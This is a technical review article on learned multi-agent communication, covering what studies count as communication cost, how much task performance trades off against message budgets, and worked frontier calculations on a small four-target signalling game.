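# Do task performance and communication efficiency trade off in learned multi-agent communication?

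## How agents learn to communicate, and what counts as efficient

Learned multi-agent communication is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents work on a common task and learn through training what to tell each other. A designer gives them a channel, such as a list of 64 numbers that each agent may send at every step, and training determines what the numbers mean. In many systems, training also determines when an agent sends a message and who receives it. Most of the experiments use small simulated worlds, such as cars at a crossing or hunters on a grid, but the idea has spread to language models. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of teams built from language models, treats the internal vectors that these models can now exchange as a counterpart of the older learned messages.

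Messages use bandwidth, battery charge, time or, with language models, paid-for tokens. A study's communication cost is whatever it counts as used by messages. The question here is whether a team must do worse at its task to lower that cost.

### The task and the training

The simplest case is a game from *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016). Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers at the same time. Every agent gets the same reward, which grows with the number of different levers pulled, and each knows only its own identity number. After reward-based training, the agents covered an average of 59% of the levers without messages and 94% with them.

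Larger tasks have the same structure spread over time. At each step, no agent sees the whole state of the world. Agent *i* receives a partial observation *o_i* and picks an action *a_i*, and the next state depends on the agents' combined actions. The team then receives a reward *r*. The agents are trained to maximise the expected sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This setting is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

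Learning is harder for an agent among other learners than for a lone agent, because its environment seems to change as the others change their behaviour. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes in detail a common remedy, which is to train agents with central information and have them act separately. During training in a simulator, an extra network called a critic can take in every agent's situation and estimate how good their joint action was, and this estimate guides the learning. The designer then discards the critic, and each agent acts on its own observation and any messages it receives. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues note that pooling observations during training is already an implicit form of communication, but the cost measures below count only what agents send after training.

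### One message through one step

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing and cannot see past the corner. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, give a general model of what happens between its observation and its action. In simplified notation:

```
h_i  = encode(o_i)             observation -> internal state
m_i  = message(h_i)            internal state -> message
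G_ij = 1 or 0                  does i send to j?
c_j  = combine(m_i, G_ij)      what j makes of all it receives
h_j' = update(h_j, c_j)        new internal state
a_j  = policy(h_j')            action
```

The first network turns the car's observation into a vector of numbers, its internal state, which usually includes some memory of earlier steps. A second network turns that state into a message, though in the simplest systems the message is just the state. A fixed rule may determine who receives the message (everyone, or everyone within range), each agent may choose its own recipients, or a central unit may choose all the links. A central unit must first receive information from all the agents, and a count of agent-to-agent links would miss that traffic.

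The receiving car combines the messages it receives into one vector, by averaging or a weighted sum, then updates its internal state and chooses whether to drive or brake. The steps from message to update make up one round. Some systems run two or more rounds before any agent acts, so the second message can reflect the first.

The sender has to learn what to say. When messages are continuous numbers, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, can trace a receiver's mistake back through the message and adjust the weights in the sender's network. Backpropagation does not work directly for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send a message, so designers train those by trial and reward or use an approximation.

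Three early systems recur in nearly every later comparison.

CommNet (Sukhbaatar et al., 2016) gives each agent the average of all the other agents' internal states: *c_j* = (1/(*J*−1)) Σ *h_i*, summed over every *i* other than *j* in a team of *J*. Every agent broadcasts, and a receiver can't tell from the average which agent sent what.

IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) introduced in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, differs from CommNet in two ways. It adds a gate, a learned switch that controls whether an agent sends to everyone or to no one, based on the agent's internal state. It also trains each agent on its own reward, whereas CommNet uses the team average.

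*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) splits a message into a signature *k_i* and a value *v_i*. Each receiver computes a query vector *q_j* and weights the values by softmax(*q_j*·*k_i*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the signature and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With this attention mechanism, a car looking out for traffic from the west can give most weight to messages from cars coming from the west, but every car still broadcasts at every step.

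### Traffic Junction and Predator-Prey

In Traffic Junction, cars enter a grid at random and follow fixed routes through one or more crossings. A car has two actions, gas (move one cell forward) and brake (stay). Two cars in the same cell collide, which carries a penalty of 10 points. Every car also loses 0.01τ points per step, where τ is the number of steps since it arrived; without this time penalty, the safest policy would be to brake at every step. An episode counts as a failure if it contains any collision. Messages help because two cars can be one step from the same cell without seeing each other.

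Sukhbaatar and colleagues let each car see the 3×3 cells around it. Singh and colleagues took that view away, so that a car knows little beyond its own position and route, and the need for messages became much plainer. Their success rates, in per cent:

| Level | No messages, team reward | CommNet | No messages, own reward | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (7×7 grid, up to 5 cars) | 30.2 | 93.0 | 29.8 | 93.0 |
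| Medium (14×14, up to 10) | 3.4 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 89.3 |
| Hard (18×18, up to 20) | 47.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 72.4 |

The medium level is harder than the hard one for silent cars because new cars arrive up to four times as often. On the hard level, CommNet's messages barely helped: it scored 50.2%, against 47.0% for silent cars, with a spread of about three points on each figure. So agents may not learn to use a channel even when it can carry plenty of numbers. IC3Net's lead in this table does not come from selective sending, because Singh and colleagues fixed its gate open for Traffic Junction.

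In Predator-Prey, several predators start at random places on a grid and search for a stationary prey. Each loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey, then stays there and earns points. In the cooperative version, it earns more for every other predator that has also arrived. If predators have no vision, they can find the prey only by stepping on it, so one that has found it can help the others greatly by sending them a message. With ten predators on a 20×20 grid, the average reward in the cooperative version was 5.77 for silent agents with individual rewards, 19.99 for CommNet and 21.09 for IC3Net.

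Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which a predator's reward does not depend on the others. They included a system with individual rewards and the gate held open, a comparison that later studies often lack. On the large grid, this system needed 50.2 steps, compared with 52.4 for IC3Net and 76.5 for CommNet. The individual rewards therefore seem to have produced the whole gain over CommNet, and the gate neither helped nor did clear harm. In the cooperative version, the gates drifted open and stayed open, which is unsurprising because the reward did not penalize messages.

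Traffic Junction and Predator-Prey each refer to a family of games. On the hard Traffic Junction level with a 3×3 view, cars that did not communicate succeeded 74.1% of the time in Das and colleagues' experiments, far more often than the blind cars in the table. In *Why and Whom to Communicate?* (Lin, Zhang and Zeng, 2026), Predator-Prey has seven predators chasing three faster prey that run away. A success rate from one paper is therefore a poor guide to the success rate in another, even when the task has the same name.

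### What studies count as cost

An early definition of efficient communication, from *Learning Multi-agent Communication under Limited-bandwidth Restriction for Internet Packet Routing* (2019), is that agents generate as few messages as possible while maintaining performance. "Few" can refer to different quantities, and studies have counted at least the following.

- Messages sent, or the share of steps at which an agent sends. The survey by Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, has examples of systems built around this count: ETCNet penalises the overall probability of sending, and SchedNet lets only a certain number of agents broadcast at a time.
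- Links, meaning sender-receiver pairs. By the rule of Lin and colleagues, one broadcast in a team of *N* uses *N*−1 links, and a request with its reply uses two. TarMAC always scores 100% on this count, however little attention a receiver pays, because the message has already gone out.
- Rounds per step.
- Numbers per message. In the experiments of *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a CommNet message has 64 numbers and a TarMAC message 48, of which 16 are signature.
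- Bits. At 32 bits per number, those 64 numbers take 2,048 bits, though a good code might need far fewer. Some studies estimate that smaller figure through message entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the messages a sender produces.
- Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, or simply bytes of text.
- Delay. When agents use the whole of the available bandwidth, messages can arrive late and hold up decisions, as *Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Communication in Network Management* (2024) notes.

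Efficiency measures also usually leave out computing time. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that attention requires computing a relevance score for every pair of agents, both in training and in use.

Different ways of counting communication can give different results for the same system. Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined the vectors their trained cars sent and found many close to zero. A count of messages or links would show these cars communicating constantly, but the near-zero vectors suggest that they were mostly silent.

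On hard Traffic Junction, Das and colleagues found that TarMAC succeeded 84.6% of the time with one round of messages and 97.1% with two. They also found that cutting the value part of each message from 64 numbers to one barely reduced success. With one round and the standard message, 16 numbers of signature and 32 of value, each car sends 48 numbers per step. With two rounds and a one-number value, it would send 2 × (16 + 1) = 34, or 29% fewer, if the signature stayed the same length. Going by these results, the two-round design should succeed clearly more often, but it needs twice as many messages, links and rounds. One round would be more efficient for a radio with a large fixed overhead per transmission, while two would be more efficient on a channel where the volume of data is the main constraint.

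Lin and colleagues argue that most studies report task reward and message frequency separately, which makes broadcasting and targeted messaging hard to compare. Their link count partly solves this problem, but it doesn't measure message length, so a system could appear efficient by putting all its information into a few very long messages.

### Checking that the messages matter

A team that never used its messages can send half as many without performing worse. A claim that a team communicates efficiently should therefore include evidence that its messages had some effect.

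Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least some message changes what the receiver does, compared with an empty one. They trained pairs of agents on small games in which one agent picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column. The program drew a new table each round, and both agents saw all the payoffs and exchanged symbols before acting. The messages looked meaningful, since on 2×2 tables the information that a symbol carried about its sender's next move was 0.202, where 0 would mean no relation.

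Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose symbols the program replaced with random ones before delivery. No message could have any effect, but the relation between symbol and move was still 0.198. The reward also barely changed, at 1.42 against 1.43. The signalling was a by-product of the design, in which one network produced both the move and the symbol from the same internal features. When they gave the symbols a separate network, the relation fell to 0.028.

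Lowe and colleagues prefer a causal test of listening, which keeps the receiver's observation fixed, swaps the message, and measures how much the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. A much more common test sets all messages to zero in a trained system and checks whether success falls. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this test, because a neural network can fail on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages removed held no useful information. To measure the value of a channel, they recommend training the whole system twice from scratch, once with the channel and once without it. Their warning probably applies less to systems with a gate, which often receive zeros during training wherever a message is missing.

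Scrambling keeps the messages looking normal but breaks their connection to the sender. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), which studies agents that plan paths around one another, shuffles the assembled messages among the agents in a trained system, and success drops. The paper notes that such interventions show only what the trained policies rely on, and that a system retrained without the same messages might find another way to do the task.

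When removing messages lowers performance, the size of the drop matters as well as its direction. In one grid experiment in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), setting all messages to zero lowered success from 89.4% to 88.6% when agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.89% to 30.26% when they could not. The paper takes the first drop as confirmation that the agents actively use their messages. That may be right, but a team that loses less than two percentage points without messages has little to lose from sending fewer, so a large cut in its messages would be weak evidence of efficiency.

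Listening can also do harm. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a case in which two language-model agents faced a question about the current temperature. Working alone, the receiving agent correctly chose the weather-search tool. When the other agent advised it to read the stored messages instead, it did so and was wrong. A causal test would score this as strong listening, so evaluations have to measure reward as well as behaviour. In a case like this one, sending no message uses the least communication and also gives the best result.

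### Two positions on the trade-off

Lin and colleagues presented a cost-benefit method called COBE at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. They write that limits on bandwidth and energy create "a fundamental trade-off between task performance and communication overhead". In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported gains in success from adding a measure of message entropy to the training objective. They say their findings "challenge the prevailing assumption" that better performance requires "complex architectures or increased communication overhead".

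The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Zhang and colleagues also compared one round of messages with two, found that the second round raised final success for four of the five systems they tried, and themselves called this "a fundamental trade-off". Lin and colleagues report that COBE earned more reward than its rivals while using fewer links. Both groups have results in which a team improves in both performance and efficiency, and both believe that communication uses resources. They leave open whether those gains came from removing waste in the systems they started from, and how much further anyone could cut communication before success had to fall.

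## The best achievable trade-off, worked out on a small game

How far a team could cut its messages before success had to fall depends on the task, and for a small enough task the answer can be calculated. A budget *b* is an upper limit on communication cost. A joint policy π settles what every agent sends and what it does. The frontier is the highest expected return at each budget:

```
F(b) = max Return(π)   over all joint policies π with Cost(π) ≤ b
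```

F depends on the task and the cost measure, not on the training method, so a trained team can be on or below the frontier but never above it.

The game has two players. The sender sees which of four equally likely targets is correct. The receiver sees only the sender's message and names a target. The team earns 1 if that target is correct and 0 otherwise, so the expected return equals the success rate. The players may agree on a code in advance.

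### Counting symbols

With *K* symbols, the receiver can make at most *K* different guesses, so it can be right about at most *K* of the four targets. One symbol gives a success rate of 0.25, the same as having no channel. Two symbols give 0.5, three give 0.75, and four or eight give 1.

The frontier never falls as the budget grows, because every policy that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) proves the related result that, if messages carry no penalty, a team whose members always send everything they observe can do at least as well as any other team. Its members know all the observations, so they can work out what the members of a quieter team would have sent, ignore the rest, and act exactly as that team would have acted. The proof assumes that messages arrive at once and without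 errors, and that agents remember everything. A neural network has to learn which parts of a message to ignore, and it may fail to do so.

The curve goes flat at four symbols, or 2 bits, because the receiver then knows everything that affects the reward. Two bits is the lossless budget, the smallest at which the team does as well as with unrestricted communication.

Now suppose the receiver only has to say which half contains the target, with targets 1 and 2 in one half and 3 and 4 in the other. One bit is always enough, although the sender still observes 2 bits. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) gives a general theorem of this kind for one informed agent and one uninformed agent. The best message depends on the receiver's advantage, which is how much better or worse each action is than its average action. The lossless rate is the entropy of this advantage, which can be far below the entropy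 of the state. In the paper's tests, codes that reconstructed the state lost 47% of the value of communication at the same rate, and needed roughly twice the rate to recover it.

The half game shows how that loss can arise. A one-bit code that separates odd-numbered targets from even-numbered ones recovers the exact target half the time, which is as good as any other one-bit code, but it gives no information about which half the target is in.

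### Silence and length as messages

Many studies limit average communication, which lets a team send more in some rounds than in others. Suppose the limit is an average of 1 bit per round. Sending one bit every round gives a success rate of 0.5. Sending two bits every other round and none in the rest gives success rates that alternate between 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625.

The sender can do better still by staying silent for target 1 and sending 0 for target 2, 1 for target 3 and 00 for target 4. The lengths are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the average is one digit per round, and the receiver is always right.

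The receiver still gets the 2 bits of information it needs each round. Message length is 0, 1 or 2 digits with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so it carries 1.5 bits, and the values of the digits carry the other 0.5. The players need a shared clock so that the receiver can tell silence from a late message and 0 from the first half of 00. Counting digits leaves out both the information carried by message length and the need for a clock.

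Silence can also carry information when a study counts messages. If the sender stays silent for target 1 and names the other three, it sends in 75% of rounds and the team never fails. A gate that dropped a quarter of the messages at random would leave the receiver guessing in those rounds, and success would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.81. Both teams send equally often, so the difference in success comes entirely from what the receiver can infer when no message arrives.

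Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, which first appeared in 2004, modeled a team whose agents can stay silent by sending a null message with no penalty, while every other message carries one. They proved that if all the non-null messages carry the same penalty, and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state, then no language does better than sending plain observations, since a shorter message would not reduce the penalty. The result does not hold when penalties differ. Two robots trying to meet on a grid might do better to send one coordinate, or a distance to a known landmark, if that carries a smaller penalty than a full position.

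### The limit with long blocks

Information theory offers a different kind of frontier, for senders that can wait. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an overview, describes its central tool, the rate-distortion function, which Shannon introduced in 1959. R(*D*) is the minimum number of bits per symbol needed to keep the average distortion at or below *D*. It never rises as *D* grows, and it is convex. In the four-target game the natural distortion is the error rate, and for error rates up to 0.75:

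```
R(D) = 2 − h(D) − D · log2(3)
h(D) = −D · log2(D) − (1 − D) · log2(1 − D)
```

Identifying the target takes 2 bits of information. A receiver with error rate *D* may remain uncertain about whether its guess is right, which accounts for *h*(*D*) bits. When the guess is wrong, it may also remain uncertain about which of the other three targets is correct, which accounts for *D* log₂ 3 bits. The message has to carry the remaining bits.

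A success rate of 0.5 then needs about 0.21 bits per round, and 0.75 needs about 0.79. With one bit per round, the success rate can reach about 0.81. To get near these figures, the sender must collect a long run of targets and encode them together, so the receiver gets its answers late. That delay is acceptable for storing images, but it makes the method useless for a car that has to brake immediately.

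The game therefore has several frontiers, depending on what counts as cost:

| Success rate | Symbols available each round | Average digits per round, if silence and length carry meaning | Bits per round over long blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The third column assumes that the sender uses only the shortest codewords. For a success rate of 0.5, the sender transmits 0 for one target and stays silent for the rest, and the receiver treats silence as one particular target. The last two rows are consistent with Shannon's limit, even though full success takes one digit and the limit is 2 bits, because the digit count leaves out the information in the message lengths.

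A trained system can trace a curve of this shape. In a toy problem, *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) varied the communication penalty, the amount that communicating subtracts from the reward. With a penalty weight of 0.00001, agents used about 110 bits per episode and almost always succeeded. At 0.0005 they used 90 bits and always succeeded. At 0.008 they used only a few bits, and success fell to 55%. So at least 20 of the 110 bits were unnecessary, and the lossless budget for that system is below 90 bits. *Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception* (2025) applies the same theory to sensor data, looking for the fewest bits that keep task loss within a limit.

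The four-target game starts afresh each round, so a mistake loses only one point. In longer tasks, a mistaken belief can affect later decisions too. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* also analyses how the lost value grows with the number of steps *H* when compression causes an error of size ε at each step. It grows like ε*H*² in the worst case, but only like ε*H* if each new step shrinks the gap between a right and a wrong belief. In experiments, the exponents of *H* were 2.01 and 1.08, close to the predicted 2 and 1. The same saving in bits can therefore reduce performance much more in a long task if the agents don't recover from misunderstandings.

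### When a message is worth its price

A penalty for each message turns the frontier into a decision problem. Goldman and Zilberstein (2003), in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, treated sending as an explicit choice alongside ordinary actions and weighed its penalty against the value of the information received. In the four-target game, if silence carries no meaning, a message that names the target raises success from 0.25 to 1, so it is worth sending at any penalty below 0.75.

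In larger tasks that value is hard to compute. Pynadath and Tambe studied the narrow case of an agent that learns its team has reached its goal and must decide whether to tell the others, who may still be working towards it. It should send the message if the expected loss from leaving them unaware is at least the penalty for sending it. The exact calculation sums over possible futures, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. An existing system called STEAM used a shortcut. It multiplied the probability of miscoordination by the penalty for miscoordination, and sent the message if the product exceeded the penalty for sending it.

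Finding the best overall policy is even harder. Pynadath and Tambe proved that deciding whether a team can reach a given return is NEXP-complete when sending messages reduces the team's reward, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Without that penalty, the problem is PSPACE-complete, about as hard as planning for a single agent that can't see everything. If there is no penalty and the agents' combined observations reveal the state, it can be solved in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein likewise found that adding penalized communication doesn't make the worst case easier. In 2003 they had already turned to a short-sighted approximation for practical use.

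For tasks like Traffic Junction, then, we can't expect to know the frontier exactly. Each trained team gives a lower bound on it, because the performance a team reaches at one budget is also achievable at any larger budget.

### Three objectives

Studies that train for efficiency usually pursue one of these goals:

```
Penalty:       maximise Return(π) − λ · Cost(π)
Budget:        maximise Return(π), subject to Cost(π) ≤ b
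Return first:  among policies with the highest Return(π),
               choose the one with the lowest Cost(π)
```

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) adopt the return-first goal in *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* and call a policy lossless if it meets that goal. They point out that most other work uses a penalty, which can give a different answer depending on λ.

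The return-first goal always selects the left-hand end of the flat stretch. A hard budget selects the same point if *b* equals the lossless budget, but if *b* is larger, the team has no reason to save the difference. A penalty also selects this point if λ is above zero but smaller than the slope of the frontier just before it flattens. With the silence-and-length code, the last half digit raises success by 0.25, a slope of 0.5, so any penalty below 0.5 per digit leads to full success. Between 0.5 and 1, the best policy uses half a digit and succeeds 75% of the time. Above 1, the best policy is to send nothing.

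With long blocks, no positive penalty ever gives exactly full success. The rate-distortion curve flattens gradually as it approaches perfection, and setting the derivative of the penalised return to zero gives:

```
D = 3 / (3 + 2^(1/λ))
```

At λ = 0.2 the best trade-off has an error rate of 8.6%, and at λ = 0.1 it has an error rate of 0.3%. A small enough penalty brings the error rate as close to zero as desired. The fall in success to 91% at λ = 0.2 therefore results from the choice of penalty and doesn't show that communication and performance conflict in general.

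Some points on a frontier cannot be reached with any penalty. Suppose the sender must use the same whole number of bits each round, and that 0, 1 and 2 bits give success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One bit beats silence only if λ is below 0.25 and beats two bits only if λ is above 0.5, so no λ makes one bit the best choice. As λ rises past 0.375, the best policy switches from two bits to none. A designer whose radio carries exactly one bit per round therefore needs a hard budget rather than a penalty.

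The dent in this frontier disappears if the team may alternate between silence and two bits, since alternation gives 0.625 at an average of one bit. This fits a general result from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proves that, for a general class of policies, the penalised problem with the right λ has the same optimal value as the problem with the budget. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) extend this to teams with partial observations. Their proofs need the set of joint policies to be convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted.

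Equal value doesn't guarantee that training on a penalty will find the intended policy. At λ = 0.375, the penalised return is the same whether the team sends two bits in every round, in no rounds or in any share between, so it doesn't favour the share that fits the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is about such limits of learning from weighted rewards.

Lin and colleagues tried penalties and budgets on a task in which seven agents try to cover seven landmarks. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

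| Training objective | Reward | Share of links used |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 40% | −7.8 ± 0.7 | 40% |
| Budget of 80% | −7.4 ± 0.9 | 80% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | −7.5 ± 1.0 | 89% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | −7.9 ± 1.1 | 47% |
| COBE | −6.2 ± 0.6 | 39% |

COBE estimates the frontier during training and steers towards its sharpest bend. The four rival teams ended up well below the frontier, and the fixed budgets and penalties that Lin and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation. COBE's policy fits within both budgets. It also earns more reward with fewer links than either penalty run, so it would score higher on the penalised objective for any λ. A perfect optimiser would therefore have found a policy at least as good as COBE's under each of the four rival objectives, so the failure lies in the training.

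On the silence-and-length frontier, the sharpest bend falls at half a digit, where the team still fails a quarter of the time, so it isn't the lossless budget either. When Lin and colleagues steered their predators towards the highest-reward end of the estimated frontier instead, reward improved from −7.2 to −6.5, and the share of links rose from 38% to 71%. The gain in reward is about the size of the spread between runs, but it hints that COBE's chosen point gives up some performance.

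### How much return a small alphabet can lose

A designer who can't compute the frontier might settle for a guarantee. Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong (2023), in *RGMComm*, proved an upper limit on the return that a team of *n* agents loses when each agent replaces its observation with one of a finite set of labels:

```
Return(full observation) − Return(labels) ≤ O(√ε · n · Qmax)
```

Each observation has a list of the values of the actions available in every situation the other agents might face. Observations with the same label form a cluster, and ε is the average cosine distance between each list and the centre of its cluster. Qmax is the length of the longest list, treated as a vector, and O(·) hides a constant. Little performance is lost if the same actions are best for all observations that share a label.

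In the four-target game, each target's list has a 1 for the correct name and 0s elsewhere. Four labels give ε = 0, so the bound guarantees no loss. Pairing the targets under two labels gives ε = 0.29, and putting all four under one label gives ε = 0.5. In the half game, two labels are enough for ε = 0, because targets in the same half have identical lists.

The formula doesn't include the number of labels. More labels allow tighter clusters and so a smaller ε, but how quickly ε falls depends on the task. The bound is also only an upper limit on the loss, and the two can fall at different rates. In the four-target game, going from one label to two lowers the true loss by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5, but lowers √ε by slightly less than a quarter.

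Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a game in which one agent has four possible observations and may send one bit to another. The average return is 39.1 if the other agent sees everything and 33.3 if it receives no message. They report 38.8 with one bit, although the highest average return possible with the payoffs they list appears to be about 38.1.

Chen and colleagues ran experiments on a version of Predator-Prey with two, three or six predators. Agents using two labels earned nearly the same reward as a policy trained with full observation, and agents using more than four labels earned more. An ideal team that sees everything can't do worse than one that sees only labels, because it could compute the labels itself. The trained policy must therefore have fallen short of the best reward possible with full observation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labels gave the agents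 a less noisy signal to learn from.

The gap between ideal and trained teams also affects claims about lossless budgets. Karten and colleagues measured lossless budgets from 0.24 to 0.82 of full message traffic, and they note that each trained model has its own. A poorly trained team can have a very low lossless budget. If the receiver in the four-target game never learned to use messages, the team would succeed 25% of the time at every budget, so its lossless budget would be zero.

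### Four ways to gain on both counts

If a study cuts communication and reports the same success or better, the simplest explanation is a flat stretch of the frontier, where communication can fall without reducing success. For example, a four-target team that goes from eight symbols to four saves one bit per round and still succeeds every time. A flat stretch can't explain a real rise in success, but chance variation between training runs can easily look like one.

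Success can rise even with fewer symbols if the original team was below the frontier. Say a sender has eight symbols but uses the same one for two of the targets. The team uses 3 bits and succeeds 75% of the time. A better training method with four symbols could bring that to 2 bits and 100%. But the same method might also have reached 100% with eight symbols, in which case the restriction didn't cause the improvement. To find out, a study would have to test the new method with eight symbols too.

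Sometimes a restriction makes learning easier, as Chen and colleagues believe happened with their labels. In that case, a team trained the same way without the restriction should do worse. But fewer options don't always help. If a sender picks a symbol at random for each of the four targets, the chance that all four symbols differ is 9% with an alphabet of four and 41% with an alphabet of eight. A larger alphabet could therefore help this team find a working code, even though the frontier is flat beyond four symbols. However, the receiver would have more symbols to learn.

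Finally, counting the digits sent may understate how much communication a team uses. A four-target team that sends two bits in alternate rounds uses one digit per round on average and succeeds 62.5% of the time. If it switches to a code in which silence has a meaning, it can use half a digit per round and succeed 75% of the time. Both figures improve because the receiver also gets information from silence, which the study doesn't count. This may save energy on a battery-powered radio, since a quiet transmitter uses little. But it saves no channel time on a shared channel that reserves a time slot for every agent, because the slot is occupied whether or not the agent transmits.

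## Charging agents for each message

A gate allows an agent to stay silent, but training does little to close it when the task is cooperative and messages carry no penalty. Singh and colleagues found that the gates in their IC3Net model stayed open in cooperative Predator-Prey, and suggested fixing them open in such tasks to speed up training. When Lin and colleagues trained IC3Net on their own tasks, it used 89% of all links in a landmark-covering task, 91% in Predator-Prey, and 70% and 98% in medium and hard Traffic Junction.

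Agents do learn to close their gates when a message would hurt the sender. Singh and colleagues also trained the prey, which earned points only until a predator reached it, and it learned to send nothing. In a competitive version, where the predators that reached the prey split a fixed reward, predators stopped sending messages once they arrived.

If a message neither helps nor harms its sender, training gives the gate little signal about whether to send it. *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) repeated that version with ten predators, and the sending rate swung widely throughout training. Kaman's IC3Net teams took 75.3 steps on average, far more than the 52.4 that Singh and colleagues reported for IC3Net. They did about as well as Singh and colleagues' silent agents with individual rewards, which took 75.0. Kaman attributes the gap between the two IC3Net results to unreported tuning in the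 original work.

Designers usually reduce communication in a cooperative task by penalizing agents for each message. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay and colleagues at Intel Labs, 2021) does this with a system called ECNet.

### Two ways to train a gate

ECNet adds gates and a communication penalty to CommNet, TarMAC, and a variant called TarMAC-Sigmoid. In TarMAC, a receiver's attention weights must add up to 1, so a missing message changes the weight of every other message. TarMAC-Sigmoid gives each message its own weight between 0 and 1, which avoids this.

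Vijay and colleagues trained the gates by two methods, both with a penalty of λ per link:

```
REINFORCE:        gate reward = team's average reward − λ · links used
Gumbel-Softmax:   maximise  policy objective − λ · links used
```

REINFORCE treats sending as another action. An agent samples "send" or "don't send" from its current probabilities. After the episode, training makes each choice more likely if a high penalised reward followed it. This works for any yes-or-no choice, but the training signal is noisy because the reward also depends on what every other agent did. The gates learn from the team's average reward because a message benefits its receivers.

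Gumbel-Softmax turns the random draw into a calculation that backpropagation can handle. The gate network produces one score for sending and one for silence, adds random noise to each, and picks the larger. In the backward pass, training replaces this hard choice with a smooth one:

```
y = softmax((x + g) / τ)
```

*x* is the scores, *g* is the noise, and τ is a temperature that makes the smooth choice nearly all-or-nothing as τ approaches zero. Training can now use a receiver's mistake to adjust the sender's gate directly. The adjustment is approximate because it is calculated from the smooth choice, while the agent acted on the hard one.

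### Silence before meaning

At the start of training, messages mean nothing. An open gate therefore brings a penalty and no benefit, so training closes it. Receivers then get no messages to learn from, and the channel can stay shut even if a shared code would add many times more reward than the penalty subtracts.

Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, worked this out for two agents. The sender knows which of two equally likely states holds, and the receiver has to guess it. Both get 1 point for a right guess and lose 1 for a wrong one. The sender communicates with probability α at a price of *c*, using symbol X with probability *p*₁ in state 1 and *p*₂ in state 2, and Y otherwise. The receiver listens with probability β, and guesses state 1 with probability *q*ₓ after X and *q*ᵧ after Y. The sender's expected reward is then:

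```
α · [ β · (p1 − p2) · (qX − qY) − c ]
```

Lőrincz and colleagues print the product with an extra factor of 2, which doesn't follow from their payoffs, but the argument holds without it. The difference *p*₁ − *p*₂ measures how well the symbols separate the states, and *q*ₓ − *q*ᵧ measures how much the guess depends on the symbol. Both differences equal 1 with a perfect shared code.

In their simulations, β started at 0.75 and the other four probabilities started between 0.4 and 0.6, so each difference was at most 0.2 and a message was worth at most 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03. At a price of 0.05, the sender always gains by sending less, even though each message would be worth 0.75 once the agents agreed on a code. They might come to agree by chance, but Lőrincz and colleagues argue that the time this takes grows exponentially with the price, and α keeps falling in the meantime. If one agent's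 code stays fixed, the other agent can learn from it.

In *Over-communicate no more* (2022), Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues saw the same failure in a maze, where a speaker that sees everything guides a listener that sees little or nothing. The pair earns 1 point if the listener reaches the goal. With a fixed penalty of 0.01 to 0.1 points per message, speakers sent few messages from the beginning, and very few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. They then started the penalty at zero and raised it in stages, typically once a pair was succeeding. Those pairs succeeded as often as pairs with no penalty, but they rarely changed a protocol once it worked and sent only slightly fewer messages.

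Making the listener stand still for a step to request a message worked better. The listener could then try out requests early in training without an explicit penalty. Listeners that could see three cells ahead, but had no memory, made an average of 2.06 requests per episode, where two are enough. They reached the goal as reliably as listeners that didn't have to stop for messages, but lost some speed. One example episode took 11 steps, including two spent on requests, while the shortest route takes 9.

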